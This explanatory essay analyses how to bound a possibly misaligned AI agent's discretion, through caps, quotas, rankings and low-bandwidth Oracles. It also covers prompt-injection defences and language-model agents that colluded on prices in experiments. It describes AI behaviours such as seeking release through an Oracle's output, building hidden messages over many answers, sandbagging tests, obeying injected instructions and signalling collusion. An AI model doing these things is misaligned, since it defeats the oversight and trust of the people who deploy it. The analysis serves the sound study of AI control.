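A limit of 0.43 is best for a funder who knows that the AI will keep the agreed direction. In the worst case, a limit *r* leaves a squared error of 0.36*d*² − 0.2*r*² whenever it binds, so loosening it reduces this error, and the best worst-case rule is no limit. The AI may then move a distance of up to 1, although the funder would never want to move more than 0.6. If the funder wanted to move less than half as far as the AI, the sign of the *r*² term would change, and the best worst-case rule would be to allow no change. A partial limit is never the best worst-case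 rule, except in the borderline case where the funder wants to move exactly half as far as the AI.

Alonso and colleagues write that constraining only the distance "triggers unpredicted deviation" in the direction. A limit that forces the AI onto a single line, such as a fixed total for the two changes, is worse than allowing no discretion, because the AI might choose any point on the line. Payments don't help either, since in the worst case the AI cares only about the money.

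The designer can also be justified in giving the agent full freedom if they agree on enough of its choices. Suppose the agent makes many choices at once, and the designer and agent disagree about some of them. If the designer restricts the disputed choices, the agent may compensate by distorting the agreed ones. Alonso and colleagues prove that, with squared losses and all facts equally likely, full freedom is the best worst-case rule if there are more than twelve agreed choices for each disputed one.

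These results don't justify trusting an agent the designer knows nothing about, because they assume the designer can predict what the agent would do if left free. Under that assumption, full freedom is the only policy with a predictable outcome. When the designer is unsure what the agent wants, tighter limits often make sense. In Bergemann and colleagues' formula, for example, the cap falls as the mean of *b*² rises. Alonso and colleagues extend their analysis to a designer who can narrow down the agent's favorite action but not identify it. A convex set is still best, but it may be small.

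Developers can often observe what a model does when it is free to choose. Learning how it responds to every possible restriction is harder, because they would have to test the same decision repeatedly under different limits.

### When the designer doesn't know how the facts are distributed

The cap of 0.717 also depends on *t* being equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a designer who knows the bias but nothing about which values of *t* are likely, and who wants the smallest possible loss at the worst value of *t*.

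With a fixed permitted set, the designer minimizes the worst-case loss by allowing either every action or only one. If the agent's action depends on the facts at all, the designer loses at least *b*² for some value of *t*. With full freedom, the loss is never more than *b*², so full freedom is best for any bias up to 1/2. For larger biases, the designer should fix the action at 1/2. With a bias of 0.4, for example, the designer should allow full freedom and will lose at most 0.16.

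Choosing the permitted set at random lowers the worst-case expected loss. Suppose the bias is 0.5, so that the best fixed set has a worst-case loss of 0.25. The designer could impose the action 1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise let the agent choose any action from 1/2 to 1. Imposing 1/4 works well when *t* is low, letting the agent choose works well when *t* is high, and the expected loss is never more than 0.1875.

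The best random rule always offers a low default action and never offers the actions just above it. Beyond this gap, it sometimes also offers an interval with randomly chosen ends. For a bias of 0.4, the default is about 0.355 and the gap extends to at least 0.445. If *t* is 0, the agent wants 0.4, but 0.4 is in the gap, so it takes the default. The guaranteed maximum falls from 0.16 to about 0.126. The rule gives the same guarantee if the designer knows only that the bias is between 0 and 0.4.

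This protection increases the average loss if the facts turn out to be evenly spread. For an agent with a bias of 0.4, the random rule then loses about 0.116 on average, compared with 0.075 for a cap of 0.6 and 0.083 for ignoring the agent.

The gap is also risky if the designer doesn't know how the agent compares second-best options. He and colleagues assume that the agent takes the closest permitted action, but an agent that strongly disliked going too low would choose the action above the gap even when the one below it was closer. The two kinds of doubt therefore require different rules, and a designer who has both can't simply combine them.

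### Actions the designer did not foresee

All these results assume that the designer knows what each permitted action does. Suppose the AI in the running case can split a project into two applications and fund both. Each award is within the cap of 0.717, but the AI can choose any total, so the average loss goes back to 0.080. The UK AI Security Institute has similarly objected that an AI's actions may have effects the designer did not foresee.

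Bergemann and colleagues leave this problem to future work and point to research on contracts by the economist Gabriel Carroll. His 2015 paper considers an employer who knows only some of the actions a worker can take. The employer can guarantee itself the most by paying the worker a fixed share of output, because the worker then gains from an unknown action only if the employer gains too. The method requires a measure of results that the agent can't distort. The designer in the running model has no such measure, because it sees the award but never learns what the project deserved.

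Asking the agent which actions exist may not help. Auster and Pavoni, in *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness*, study an agent that knows of feasible actions the designer hasn't thought of. They find that under some conditions the agent does best by not revealing these actions, because a designer who knows of fewer options loses more by restricting the agent and so gives it more freedom.

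A list of allowed actions is safer here than a list of banned ones, because anything the designer forgot is forbidden. But it doesn't prevent split awards, because each step is on the allowed list. To prevent them, the designer would have to limit the total paid to each applicant as well as the size of each award.

The agent must also be unable to act outside its permitted set. The harm from breaking a limit depends on which actions the limit excludes. If the biased agent in the running case escaped the cap in 3% of its decisions, the average loss would rise by only about 0.001, because those awards would be 0.4 too large. But if the excluded actions are like the rare dangerous projects, and each causes a loss of 100, taking one in every thousand decisions would add 0.1 to the average loss, more than twice the entire loss under the cap. A ban on disastrous actions therefore has to hold almost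 every time, whereas a limit on the size of ordinary decisions can sometimes fail.

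## Quotas and rankings over many decisions

A cap on single awards still leaves a biased agent some room to be too generous on every project, and the best cap depends on how biased the agent might be. A designer who delegates many decisions can fix the totals instead. If the agent has to give out a set list of awards, giving one project more means giving another less, so an agent that wants every award to be larger can't raise them all.

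### Ranking a batch

Suppose the agent in the running model sees two projects that merit 0.2 and 0.6, and must award 1/3 to one and 2/3 to the other. An unbiased agent loses 0.022 in total if it gives the larger award to the better project, and 0.289 if it reverses them. An agent with a bias of 0.4 loses 0.182 and 0.449 in the same cases. The bias adds 0.16 to both losses, so it doesn't affect the choice.

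The same holds for any number of projects and any constant bias. Once the list of awards is fixed, the agent can only affect the sum of each award multiplied by that project's *t*. It does best by matching the largest award to the highest *t*, the next largest to the next highest, and so on, so the designer only needs the agent to rank the projects.

Frankel shows that this works for a much wider class of objectives, those with *increasing differences*. An objective has this property if moving to a larger action is worth at least as much to the agent when *t* is high as when *t* is low. The class includes the objectives of agents that are lenient, harsh, or too fond of extreme awards. If such an agent has put two projects in the wrong order, swapping them never makes the agent worse off, nor does it hurt a designer whose preferences also have increasing differences. Frankel calls a rule *aligned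 delegation* if every allowed type of agent can do its best by acting as though it shared the designer's preferences.

In the running model with *N* independent projects, the best list gives the project ranked *i*-th from the bottom an award of *i*/(*N* + 1), the average merit of a project in that position. The average loss per project is 1/(6(*N* + 1)).

| Projects in the batch | Average loss per project |
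|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.008 |

With one project there is nothing to rank, so the designer takes the fixed action of 1/2. With three projects, the loss is already slightly below the best single cap's loss of 0.044, even though the designer no longer needs to know how likely each bias is.

Frankel judges each rule by its worst case across a class of objectives the agent might have, assuming that the designer knows how the facts are distributed. If the class is wide enough, no rule beats the ranking. A designer might offer a generous list and a strict one, hoping the agent would use the generous list for strong batches. But some agents in the class care so much about large awards that they would always pick the generous list, so offering them both lists has the same result as imposing the generous one. Frankel's proof extends this argument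 to every kind of flexibility, because the class also contains agents with other extreme preferences, such as caring above all about how spread out the awards are.

Quotas can also be best by other standards. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) proves that when a receiver must act on what a persuasive sender reveals, a quota rule minimizes the receiver's worst-case regret among all decision rules.

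### Quotas and budgets

A ranking requires the agent to see the whole batch before anyone acts. If cases arrive one at a time, the designer can use a *sequential quota*, which gives the agent a list of actions and lets it use each one once.

Increasing differences no longer guarantee good behavior under this rule. Suppose an agent must approve one of two projects and reject the other, and the first to arrive is middling. A designer who considers a middling project almost as bad as a poor one would reject it and hope for something better. An agent who considers it almost as good as an excellent one would approve it. Both rank the projects in the same order, but they disagree about how a middling project compares with an unknown one. Frankel therefore assumes that both have quadratic losses, so they judge an unknown project by its expected merit. The agent's ideal action may still be any increasing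 function of that merit.

A designer who knows more about the agent's objective can give the agent more freedom. If the agent has a constant bias, the designer needs to fix only the total of the awards, called a *budget*. The agent then can't raise the average, so it spreads the money as the designer would. If the agent may also exaggerate or understate the differences between projects by a constant factor, the designer can fix the variance of the awards as well as their average.

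The table gives average losses per project for ten projects in the running model. It extends Frankel's examples, which stop at three cases for the sequential rules.

| What the designer fixes | What it must know about the agent | Whole batch at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every award on the list | Increasing differences, or quadratic losses if cases arrive one at a time | 0.015 | 0.032 |
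| Average and variance of the awards | Quadratic losses and an ideal award that rises in a straight line with merit | 0.010 | Not calculated |
| Average award | Quadratic losses and a constant bias | 0.008 | 0.024 |

The budget has the lowest loss but depends on the strongest assumption. If the agent wants the differences between awards to be three times as large as the designer does, under the budget it gives far too much to good projects and far too little to poor ones, and the loss rises to about 0.31. Under the ranking rule, the same agent causes a loss of only 0.015.

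All of these rules need adjusting when some cases matter more than others. Suppose an important project counts double and merits 0.4, an ordinary project merits 0.5, and the awards are again 1/3 and 2/3. An unbiased agent gives the larger award to the ordinary project. An agent with a bias of 0.4 gives it to the important project, where it values generosity most. Frankel's solution uses three awards. The ordinary project gets either the lowest or the highest, and a coin toss decides whether the important project gets the middle award or the opposite extreme. On average, the total project weight assigned to each award is then the same whichever project the agent ranks higher. For a budget, it is enough to weight each award by the project's importance.

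### When the agent wants a different order

The ranking rule removes the effect of disagreement about how large awards should be, but not the effect of disagreement about which projects deserve the larger ones. If an agent wants the order reversed and gives the highest award to the weakest project, the average loss rises by (*N* − 1)/(3(*N* + 1)), according to a calculation for the running model that is not in Frankel's paper. For ten projects, the loss rises from 0.015 to about 0.29, more than three times the 0.083 that the designer would lose without the agent. The rule still limits the damage somewhat, since a hostile agent that could choose any award between 0 and 1 would cause a loss of 0.58.

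An agent doesn't have to be hostile to do harm. It might rank projects by how well the applicants write, or favor one university. Let ρ be the correlation between the agent's ranking and the true one, and let *g* be the amount by which an honest ranking reduces the loss, which is (*N* − 1)/(12(*N* + 1)), or 0.068 for ten projects. The average loss is then

loss = 1/12 + *g*(1 − 2ρ).

| Agent's ranking of ten projects | ρ | Average loss |
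|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.015 |
| Half right | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Unrelated to merit | 0 | 0.152 |
| Reversed | −1 | 0.288 |

So the agent is worth using only if its ranking has a correlation of more than 0.5 with the true one, however large the batch. If the agent is either honest or hostile, the chance that it is honest must exceed 75%. Honest mistakes and bad aims count the same in the formula. Sandström and Thelwall found a correlation of 0.22 between language models' scores and experts' scores, which would be far too low if the experts were right.

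A designer who doubts the agent can make the awards more equal. The best adjustment multiplies each award's distance from 1/2 by ρ, which lowers the loss to 1/12 − *g*ρ². If there is a 10% chance that the agent is hostile, ρ is 0.8 on average and the loss is about 0.040. With this adjustment, a weak agent does no harm on average as long as ρ is above zero, but it does little good. At a correlation of 0.22, the loss is 0.080, only slightly below 1/12.

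The rule also does not protect against an applicant who has hidden an instruction in a proposal. If the agent ranks nine of the ten projects honestly but puts a randomly chosen one at the top, the average loss rises from 0.015 to 0.042. Part of this increase falls on the other nine projects, because each one that the favored project overtakes moves down a place.

### Linked decisions and unusual batches

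Rules that fix totals can also help several agents decide together. Suppose two reviewers vote on one proposal, which each may feel strongly or mildly about. Asking how strongly they feel is useless, because both have a reason to say "strongly". If they vote on a hundred proposals and each can claim strong feelings on only fifty, they do best to save those claims for the proposals they do feel strongly about.

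Jackson and Sonnenschein turned this idea into a general result in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007). Each agent reports its preferences on many separate copies of a decision, and must report each preference as often as it is expected to occur. For any decision rule that is efficient for the agents themselves, the share of wrong decisions approaches zero as the number of copies grows, without any need for payments.

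Requiring efficiency for the agents is restrictive when the designer's goals differ from theirs. In *Quota Mechanisms*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) replace this requirement with a weaker condition, *cyclical monotonicity*. A decision rule meets it if no group of an agent's possible types would gain on average by trading the outcomes that the rule assigns them. For example, a rule that favors stronger projects meets the condition if the reviewer is only lenient, because swapping a weak project's award with a strong one's would make things worse by the reviewer's own standards. The same rule fails if the reviewer wants the order reversed. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that no way of linking decisions can approximate a rule that fails this condition, even with payments and any number of cases, so giving a hostile agent more decisions doesn't make it more useful.

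The usual objection to quotas is that a particular batch may not fit them. Ball and Kattwinkel ask what happens if every student in a class deserves an A. Jackson and Sonnenschein give the example of a seller with 500 items who happens to value all of them highly and would lose money if required to claim low values for some. In their version for voluntary participants, the seller may withdraw, but only from all 500 sales at once.

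Under a quota, chance forces some reports to be false, but their share falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. In one of Ball and Kattwinkel's examples, a doctor must prescribe to 100 patients according to a quota, and the expected number who get the wrong medication is at most five. The share of errors caused by a wrong quota doesn't shrink as the number of patients grows. If the quota underestimates the need for a drug by one percentage point, slightly under 2% of patients may get the wrong medication even in a very large practice. Among all ways of linking the decisions, quotas give the best guarantee against this kind of mistake.

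A quota that doesn't match the actual cases can produce more false reports than the mismatch requires, because one forced misreport may lead to others. Suppose a funder's AI must give one full grant, one half grant and one rejection, but two of the three projects deserve full grants and the third deserves half. The AI could meet the quota with one false report by rejecting a project that deserves full funding. But it would rather give that project half and reject the third, which makes two reports false. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) uses a similar case to correct the original paper's claim that agents would misreport as rarely as the quota allows. That paper's main result still holds. In the funding example, the extra false report helps the funder, because with squared errors the total loss is 0.5 rather than 1.

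Dependence between cases is more serious, since a larger batch doesn't average it away. Suppose half of all batches in the running model are weak, with every *t* between 0 and 1/2, and the other half are strong, with every *t* between 1/2 and 1. Over many batches, *t* is still equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, but the designer can't learn from a ranking whether a batch is weak or strong. Even with the best list of awards for this situation, the average loss for ten projects is 0.066, compared with 0.015 when the projects are independent. With this dependence, the loss never falls below 0.0625, however large the batches are. A designer who assumed independence and kept the original list would lose 0.083, which is no better than doing without the agent.

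Frankel's proof also covers dependent cases, so a ranking is still the best rule against an agent whose objective could be anything in the class. But if the designer knows that the bias is either 0 or 0.4, the single cap is now better, because its loss of 0.044 doesn't depend on how cases are grouped. The designer could also ask the agent whether each batch is weak or strong, but would have to fix the number of batches the agent may call strong. Otherwise an agent with an upward bias would have reason to call nearly all batches strong.

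### An AI that may be an opponent

The rules so far assume the agent at least agrees with the designer about which cases are better. Fudenberg and Liang drop this assumption in the June 2026 version of their paper. Their AI either maximizes or minimizes the designer's payoff, which is again 1 for each patient rightly treated and −1 for each wrongly treated. The designer knows what share of each group of patients would benefit, fixes the share the AI must treat, and lets the AI choose the patients.

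Fixing the share already removes one way of doing harm. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Liang, where 40% of patients need treatment, a hostile AI could lower the average payoff to −0.6 with a false report. With the share fixed at 40%, it can wrongly treat at most 40% of patients, so the worst result is −0.4. An aligned AI still achieves 0.4.

If half the patients in a group would benefit from treatment, treating everyone and treating nobody both give an average payoff of 0. Fudenberg and Liang call this the *distrust point* because the AI has no influence there, so the best and worst cases are the same. If the designer tells the AI to treat half the group, an aligned AI picks exactly the patients who would benefit, for an average payoff of 0.5, and a hostile one picks exactly the others, for −0.5. This is the *reliance point*, where an aligned AI has the most room to help.

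The line between the two points is the *frontier*, which contains every combination of best and worst case where the designer can't improve one without worsening the other. Telling the AI to treat a quarter of the group gives 0.25 and −0.25, halfway along the line. Changing the quota therefore changes the size of the possible gain and loss but not the ratio between them. A designer who gives the worst case more weight than the best case should treat everyone alike, and one who gives it less weight should use the AI fully.

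The designer can get better terms only by limiting what the AI can learn about the patients. Fudenberg and Liang describe such a limit with two numbers, the lowest and highest chance of benefiting that the AI's information could reveal for any patient. The table applies their formulas to the group in which half the patients benefit.

| Chances of benefiting that the AI's information can reveal | Share treated | Aligned AI | Hostile AI |
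|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/2 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0 to 1 | 1/4 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1/4 to 3/4 | 1/2 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1/3 to 1 | 1/4 | +0.25 | −0.08 |
| 0.4 to 1 | 1/6 | +0.17 | −0.03 |

Blurring the information equally in both directions has the same effect as lowering the quota. A one-sided limit works much better. Suppose the AI can identify patients who are certain to benefit but can't tell whether anyone's chance is below 1/3. An aligned AI can still find a quarter of the group to treat successfully. A hostile AI wants the patients with the worst chances, but the worst it can find still have a 1/3 chance of benefiting. The possible gain is then three times the possible loss.

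The limit is one-sided because, when the AI chooses whom to treat, only a hostile AI needs to recognize people for whom treatment will clearly fail. When most of a group would benefit, the sensible default is to treat everyone and have the AI choose whom to leave untreated. The designer should then allow clear evidence that treatment will fail and blur the evidence that it will succeed.

This protection works best in groups where the possible defaults are about equally good. No limit can raise the lowest chance of benefiting above the group's average, so if only 10% of patients benefit, a hostile AI can always find patients with at most a 10% chance of benefiting. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, treatment helps 4/9 of the youngest patients, 7/10 of the middle age group and 1/10 of the oldest. By their formulas, a designer should stop using the AI for the oldest group once the worst case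 gets about 56% of the weight, for the middle group at about 71%, and for the youngest at 90%.

A funder could apply the same method to grants. If past rounds show that slightly fewer than half of the proposals in some field succeed, the funder could fix the number of awards and show the AI strong evidence of promise, such as successful pilot results, while withholding details that would reveal hopeless projects. But the funder would have to know how much the AI could infer from the remaining material. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the designer can choose these limits freely, and leave open how to derive them from real data. A capable AI might infer a withheld detail from the rest of the proposal, and a hostile one could then find worse projects to fund than the funder had allowed for.

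## Repeated answers, side effects and collusion

Caps and quotas limit an agent's influence on the decisions in front of it. But its answers can also add up to a longer message, change the facts they describe, pass on a stranger's lie, or act as signals to another agent.

### An Oracle with a short list of answers

An *Oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) pessimistically assumes that an Oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible outputs would lead people to release it, and that release gives it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an Oracle that can write anything will send that output, whatever the question.

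A *low-bandwidth Oracle* must pick its answer from a list that people fix in advance, such as "yes" and "no". If no answer on the list leads to its release, the most the Oracle can get is the reward for a good answer, so its preference for being free no longer affects what it picks. Suppose the list contains *m* companies and the question is which one's shares will do best next week. If the company the Oracle picks finishes in place *r*, the reward can be (*m* − *r*)/(*m* − 1), which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst.

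This works because the Oracle is dangerous only if it would get more reward from being released than from answering. An agent that wanted bad outcomes for their own sake would pick the most harmful item on the list.

People must also be right that every item is harmless. They can check the items one by one, or estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and allow only shorter messages. The second method requires guessing what a very intelligent system could do with a short text.

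The last condition is that the reward is *episodic*, meaning that the Oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer and must receive it before anyone asks the next question. This can make the design very slow. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an Oracle, Armstrong gives the example of choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The Oracle gets its reward after a year. Until then nobody may ask it anything else or, as a rule, consult another Oracle on the same problem, so the funder gets one answer a year.

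### How answers add up

A system limited to yes-or-no answers can convey any text if it gives enough of them. Critics of Oracles worry that a patient system would answer honestly until people trusted it, then use a series of answers to lead them through a plan they would have rejected if they had seen all of it.

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among four options carries two bits. In the running model, the best list of evenly spaced midpoints had four replies. An agent that uses this list for 1,000 projects can send up to 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters of ordinary text. A quota that requires the agent to use each reply exactly 250 times lowers this maximum only slightly, to about 1,985 bits.

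Checking the answers reduces the total much more. Suppose each of the 1,000 questions has one right answer, and the designer will shut the agent down if more than ten answers are wrong. The agent then has about 2<sup>94</sup> acceptable sequences of answers to choose from, so it can add at most 94 bits to what the right answers convey. It can add more when several answers to a question would seem reasonable, as with most grant proposals.

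Armstrong and O'Rourke show why a list of answers that is safe to use once may be unsafe to use repeatedly. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is harmless, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half would be harmless alone, but together they might form a message that gets both Oracles released. The method is safe only if people can check the first half, give the first Oracle its reward and shut it down before they start the second. Three unchecked answers from a list of four would also exceed the 5-bit limit, because each carries 2 bits.

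The main reply to the critics is that an episodic Oracle has no reason to start a message that only later answers could finish. The designer can also write all the questions beforehand, so no answer can influence later questions. But both sides agree that the argument depends on the Oracle being indifferent to later episodes. A commenter on Armstrong's post *Oracle paper* asked whether this simply assumed that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong replied that designers give the Oracle its reward and can, at least in theory, make it episodic.

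This reply is weaker for systems that acquire their aims through training. A developer can reward each answer separately and still get a model with aims that extend beyond the current answer. Models that underperform on tests to avoid later restrictions already behave as if they have such aims.

Another commenter pointed out that Oracles may be linked even if none of them can affect the others, because an Oracle that expects similar systems to reason as it does could treat its own answer as evidence of what they have already said. The comment was about a different design, but the same reasoning might let copies of one model coordinate on the parts of a message without communicating.

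### Answers that change the facts

A short answer can also come true because people acted on it. If an Oracle predicts that a share will rise and investors rush to buy it, their buying alone may raise the price.

In a simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke, publishing a profit forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 without a forecast makes 7.8 if the published forecast is 6. A forecast of 10.5 would be exactly right, so an Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would announce 10.5.

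Their other design, the *counterfactual Oracle*, avoids this by earning rewards only when nobody reads its answer. It learns to forecast 6, which is what would happen if nobody saw a forecast, so its published forecasts are wrong whenever they affect the result. A low-bandwidth Oracle lacks this protection because people always see its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking it only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not it replies.

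Funding decisions rarely meet this condition, since money helps whichever project gets it. Their solution is to fund both the Oracle's choice and another project picked at random, and to reward the Oracle according to how much better its choice does than the random one. This removes the advantage of being funded from the comparison, but not the project's other effects. A commenter on Armstrong's *Contest* imagined a dangerous AI that was about to emerge and would give the Oracle its maximum reward if the AI took over. If one of the listed options would stop that AI, the Oracle would recommend a different one, and every option could still look harmless to the people who wrote the list.

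### Numbers in place of text

An AI agent with no harmful aims can still pass on an attacker's instructions. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker plants these instructions in text that the agent will read. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that divides the work between two agents. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text but can't choose the system's actions, while a privileged agent chooses them without seeing the text. The quarantined agent may send the privileged agent only numbers, yes-or-no values, and choices from a list that the designer wrote, none of which can contain an instruction written by the attacker.

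They tested the method on three tasks:

- A shopping agent received two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance.
- A calendar agent received a list of the time slots that the other person had suggested.
- A bug-fixing agent received the type of bug, the likely size of the repair, and the numbers of the suspicious files and lines.

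| Task | Attacks that succeed, free text | Attacks that succeed, restricted | Tasks completed, free text | Tasks completed, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The completion rates come from runs without an attack. The restriction did not measurably lower them in shopping or scheduling, where a few numbers contain nearly everything the agent needs. In bug fixing, it reduced successful repairs from 123 to 81 out of 180. Jacob and colleagues think this is because repairs depend so much on the written explanation in a bug report. To try to make up for the loss, they had another agent draft three repair plans from the restricted data. A judge that had read the original report then picked the best plan but could return only its number.

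The restriction stops a stranger from giving the privileged agent orders, but the values that agent receives can still be false. A fake review can earn a 10, and a fake bug report can send the agent to the wrong file. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception. Their test attacks tried to make the agents leave a product page, reveal a calendar or create a file, so the zeros in the table are not evidence about attacks designed to produce false scores.

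The effect of a false value depends on how the designer uses it. The shopping agent uses the median score, so one fake review among nine has little effect, but someone who writes five of them can set the median. A grant applicant may need to corrupt only one score. If a hidden instruction gets the AI reviewer to give the proposal the 6 the applicant wanted, that score still passes every format check.

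### Agents that misreport together

*Group strategy-proofness* extends strategy-proofness to agents who misreport together, and economists define it in two ways. *Group Obvious Strategy-proofness* (Arribillaga, Massó and Neme, 2025) defines it as requiring only that at least one member of the group does not gain. Under the definition in *Collusion-proof and Fair Auctions* (Hagen, 2019), if any member gains, another must lose.

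Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction value the item at $100 and $60. If both bid honestly, the first wins, pays $60 and makes a $40 profit. If the second bids zero instead, the first gets the item for free and makes $100, while the second still gets nothing. The auction therefore fails Hagen's test. It passes the weaker test because only the winner can make a profit, so the bidders can't all gain. But if the winner secretly pays the other bidder $20, both do better than if they had bid honestly, with profits of $80 and $20.

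A clock auction doesn't prevent this, since the second bidder can leave at the start. The auction is obviously strategy-proof, but that protects against group manipulation only in the weaker sense, and only if the members can't pay each other.

Sequential choice does better as long as agents can't pay each other. When agents take turns picking from what is left, an agent can help a later one only by giving up something it prefers, so the rule passes Hagen's test if no agent is indifferent between two items. Payments can make collusion worthwhile here also. Suppose the first agent values item X at 10 and Y at 9, while the second values X at 10 and Y at 2. The first would normally take X, but if it takes Y and the second pays it 3, the first ends up with 12 instead of 10 and the second with 7 instead of 2. The deal also raises the total value from 12 to 19, so it should suit a designer who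 only wants to maximize that total.

Few rules withstand collusion by groups that can make side payments. In *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, Goldberg and Hartline (2004) study agents whose private information is a single number, such as the value of an item. They find that if no group can ever raise its combined profit by colluding, the mechanism must essentially offer each agent a take-it-or-leave-it price set in advance.

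Even fixed prices can fail to prevent collusion if one agent's choice affects what another can buy. Suppose a seller offers a single item to one bidder for $50 and, if that bidder declines, to another for $40. The item is worth $55 to the first bidder and $100 to the second. An honest first bidder buys and gains $5. If the first bidder declines, the second gains $60 and can pay the first more than $5 for declining, leaving both better off. Offering the item to only one bidder removes the problem, but the item may then go to someone who values it less, or to nobody.

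AI agents may not need money to collude. Two copies of a model that favor the same applicant can act as one agent with two votes, without either paying the other.

Bidders can also collude by taking turns instead of making payments. Suppose two bidders meet in many second-price auctions and each values every item at $60. Honest bidding earns them nothing, because the winner always pays $60. If they alternate, with one bidding $60 and the other zero, each earns an average of $30 per auction. Each can tell from the bids whether the other is still cooperating.

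### Prices as signals

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models would cooperate in this way without being told to. Two agents ran competing firms for 300 periods, and each agent's only action was to set its own price. Each saw both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The prompt told each agent to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or say that the rival was an AI.

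Under the experiment's demand formula, the competitive price is 1.47 and the price a monopolist would set for both firms is 1.92. Fish and colleagues did 21 runs of GPT-4 with each of two prompts. Prices in the last 50 periods averaged 1.69 with a prompt that included a reminder that undercutting the competitor usually brings more sales. They were higher still with the other prompt, which repeated the instruction to protect profitability, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones made almost no difference.

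Undercutting pays only in the short run. Each firm earns 33.75 per period at the monopoly price and 22.29 at the competitive price. By the same formula, a firm that undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price can earn about 41 in that period. If the rival responds by pricing competitively from then on, the firm gains about 7 once and loses about 11 in every later period, compared with keeping the monopoly price.

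The agents seem to have acted on this kind of reasoning. Their notes mentioned avoiding price wars, and each firm tended to raise or lower its price after its rival did. To test whether the notes mattered, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

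The problem persists with more capable models. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the prompt that had led to the higher prices, the average price was 1.79. They also found that bidders in repeated first-price auctions could keep their bids low, depending on the prompt. Earlier work described in *Institutional AI* (2026) found that language-model firms selling several goods divided the markets between them without communicating directly.

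Making the action even narrower is unlikely to help. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which each seller has only two possible prices. Sufficiently patient sellers can still keep prices high, because one price rewards cooperation and the other punishes cheating. In the paper's experiments with DeepSeek-R1 agents, which could choose from more than two prices, the result depended heavily on who was competing.

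| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and a simpler learning algorithm that keeps adapting | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Neither using different agents nor increasing their number reliably prevents collusion. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one left prices 21% above the competitive level, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. In one run reported in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), four agents all held their prices at the highest permitted level from period 74 onward.

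Bichler and colleagues also reproduced the basic result of Fish and colleagues, then changed the design one part at a time. When they limited the agents to 21 possible prices, prices stayed near the monopoly level. Each choice among 21 prices can carry about 4.4 bits, so over 300 periods each agent could still send up to about 1,300 bits, far more than cooperation requires.

Limiting what the agents could see had a much larger effect. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the detailed history with a summary, cut the excess over the competitive price roughly in half. Doing both, and also having each agent choose a set of probabilities for different prices once every 50 periods, removed about 87% of the excess. Each version had only five runs, and the results of the information changes varied widely.

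A funder that uses the same two AI reviewers in every round could apply this by hiding each one's past scores from the other. Otherwise each could favor the other's preferred applicants and retaliate when the other stopped. However, an agent can sometimes infer what it isn't shown. In another run by Bichler and colleagues, one agent saw everything and the other saw only its own results. The second agent learned from its sales that high prices were still profitable and followed its rival in raising them. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, compared with a competitive level of about 0.13 and a maximum of 0.36. The agent with less information earned 71% of the profit.
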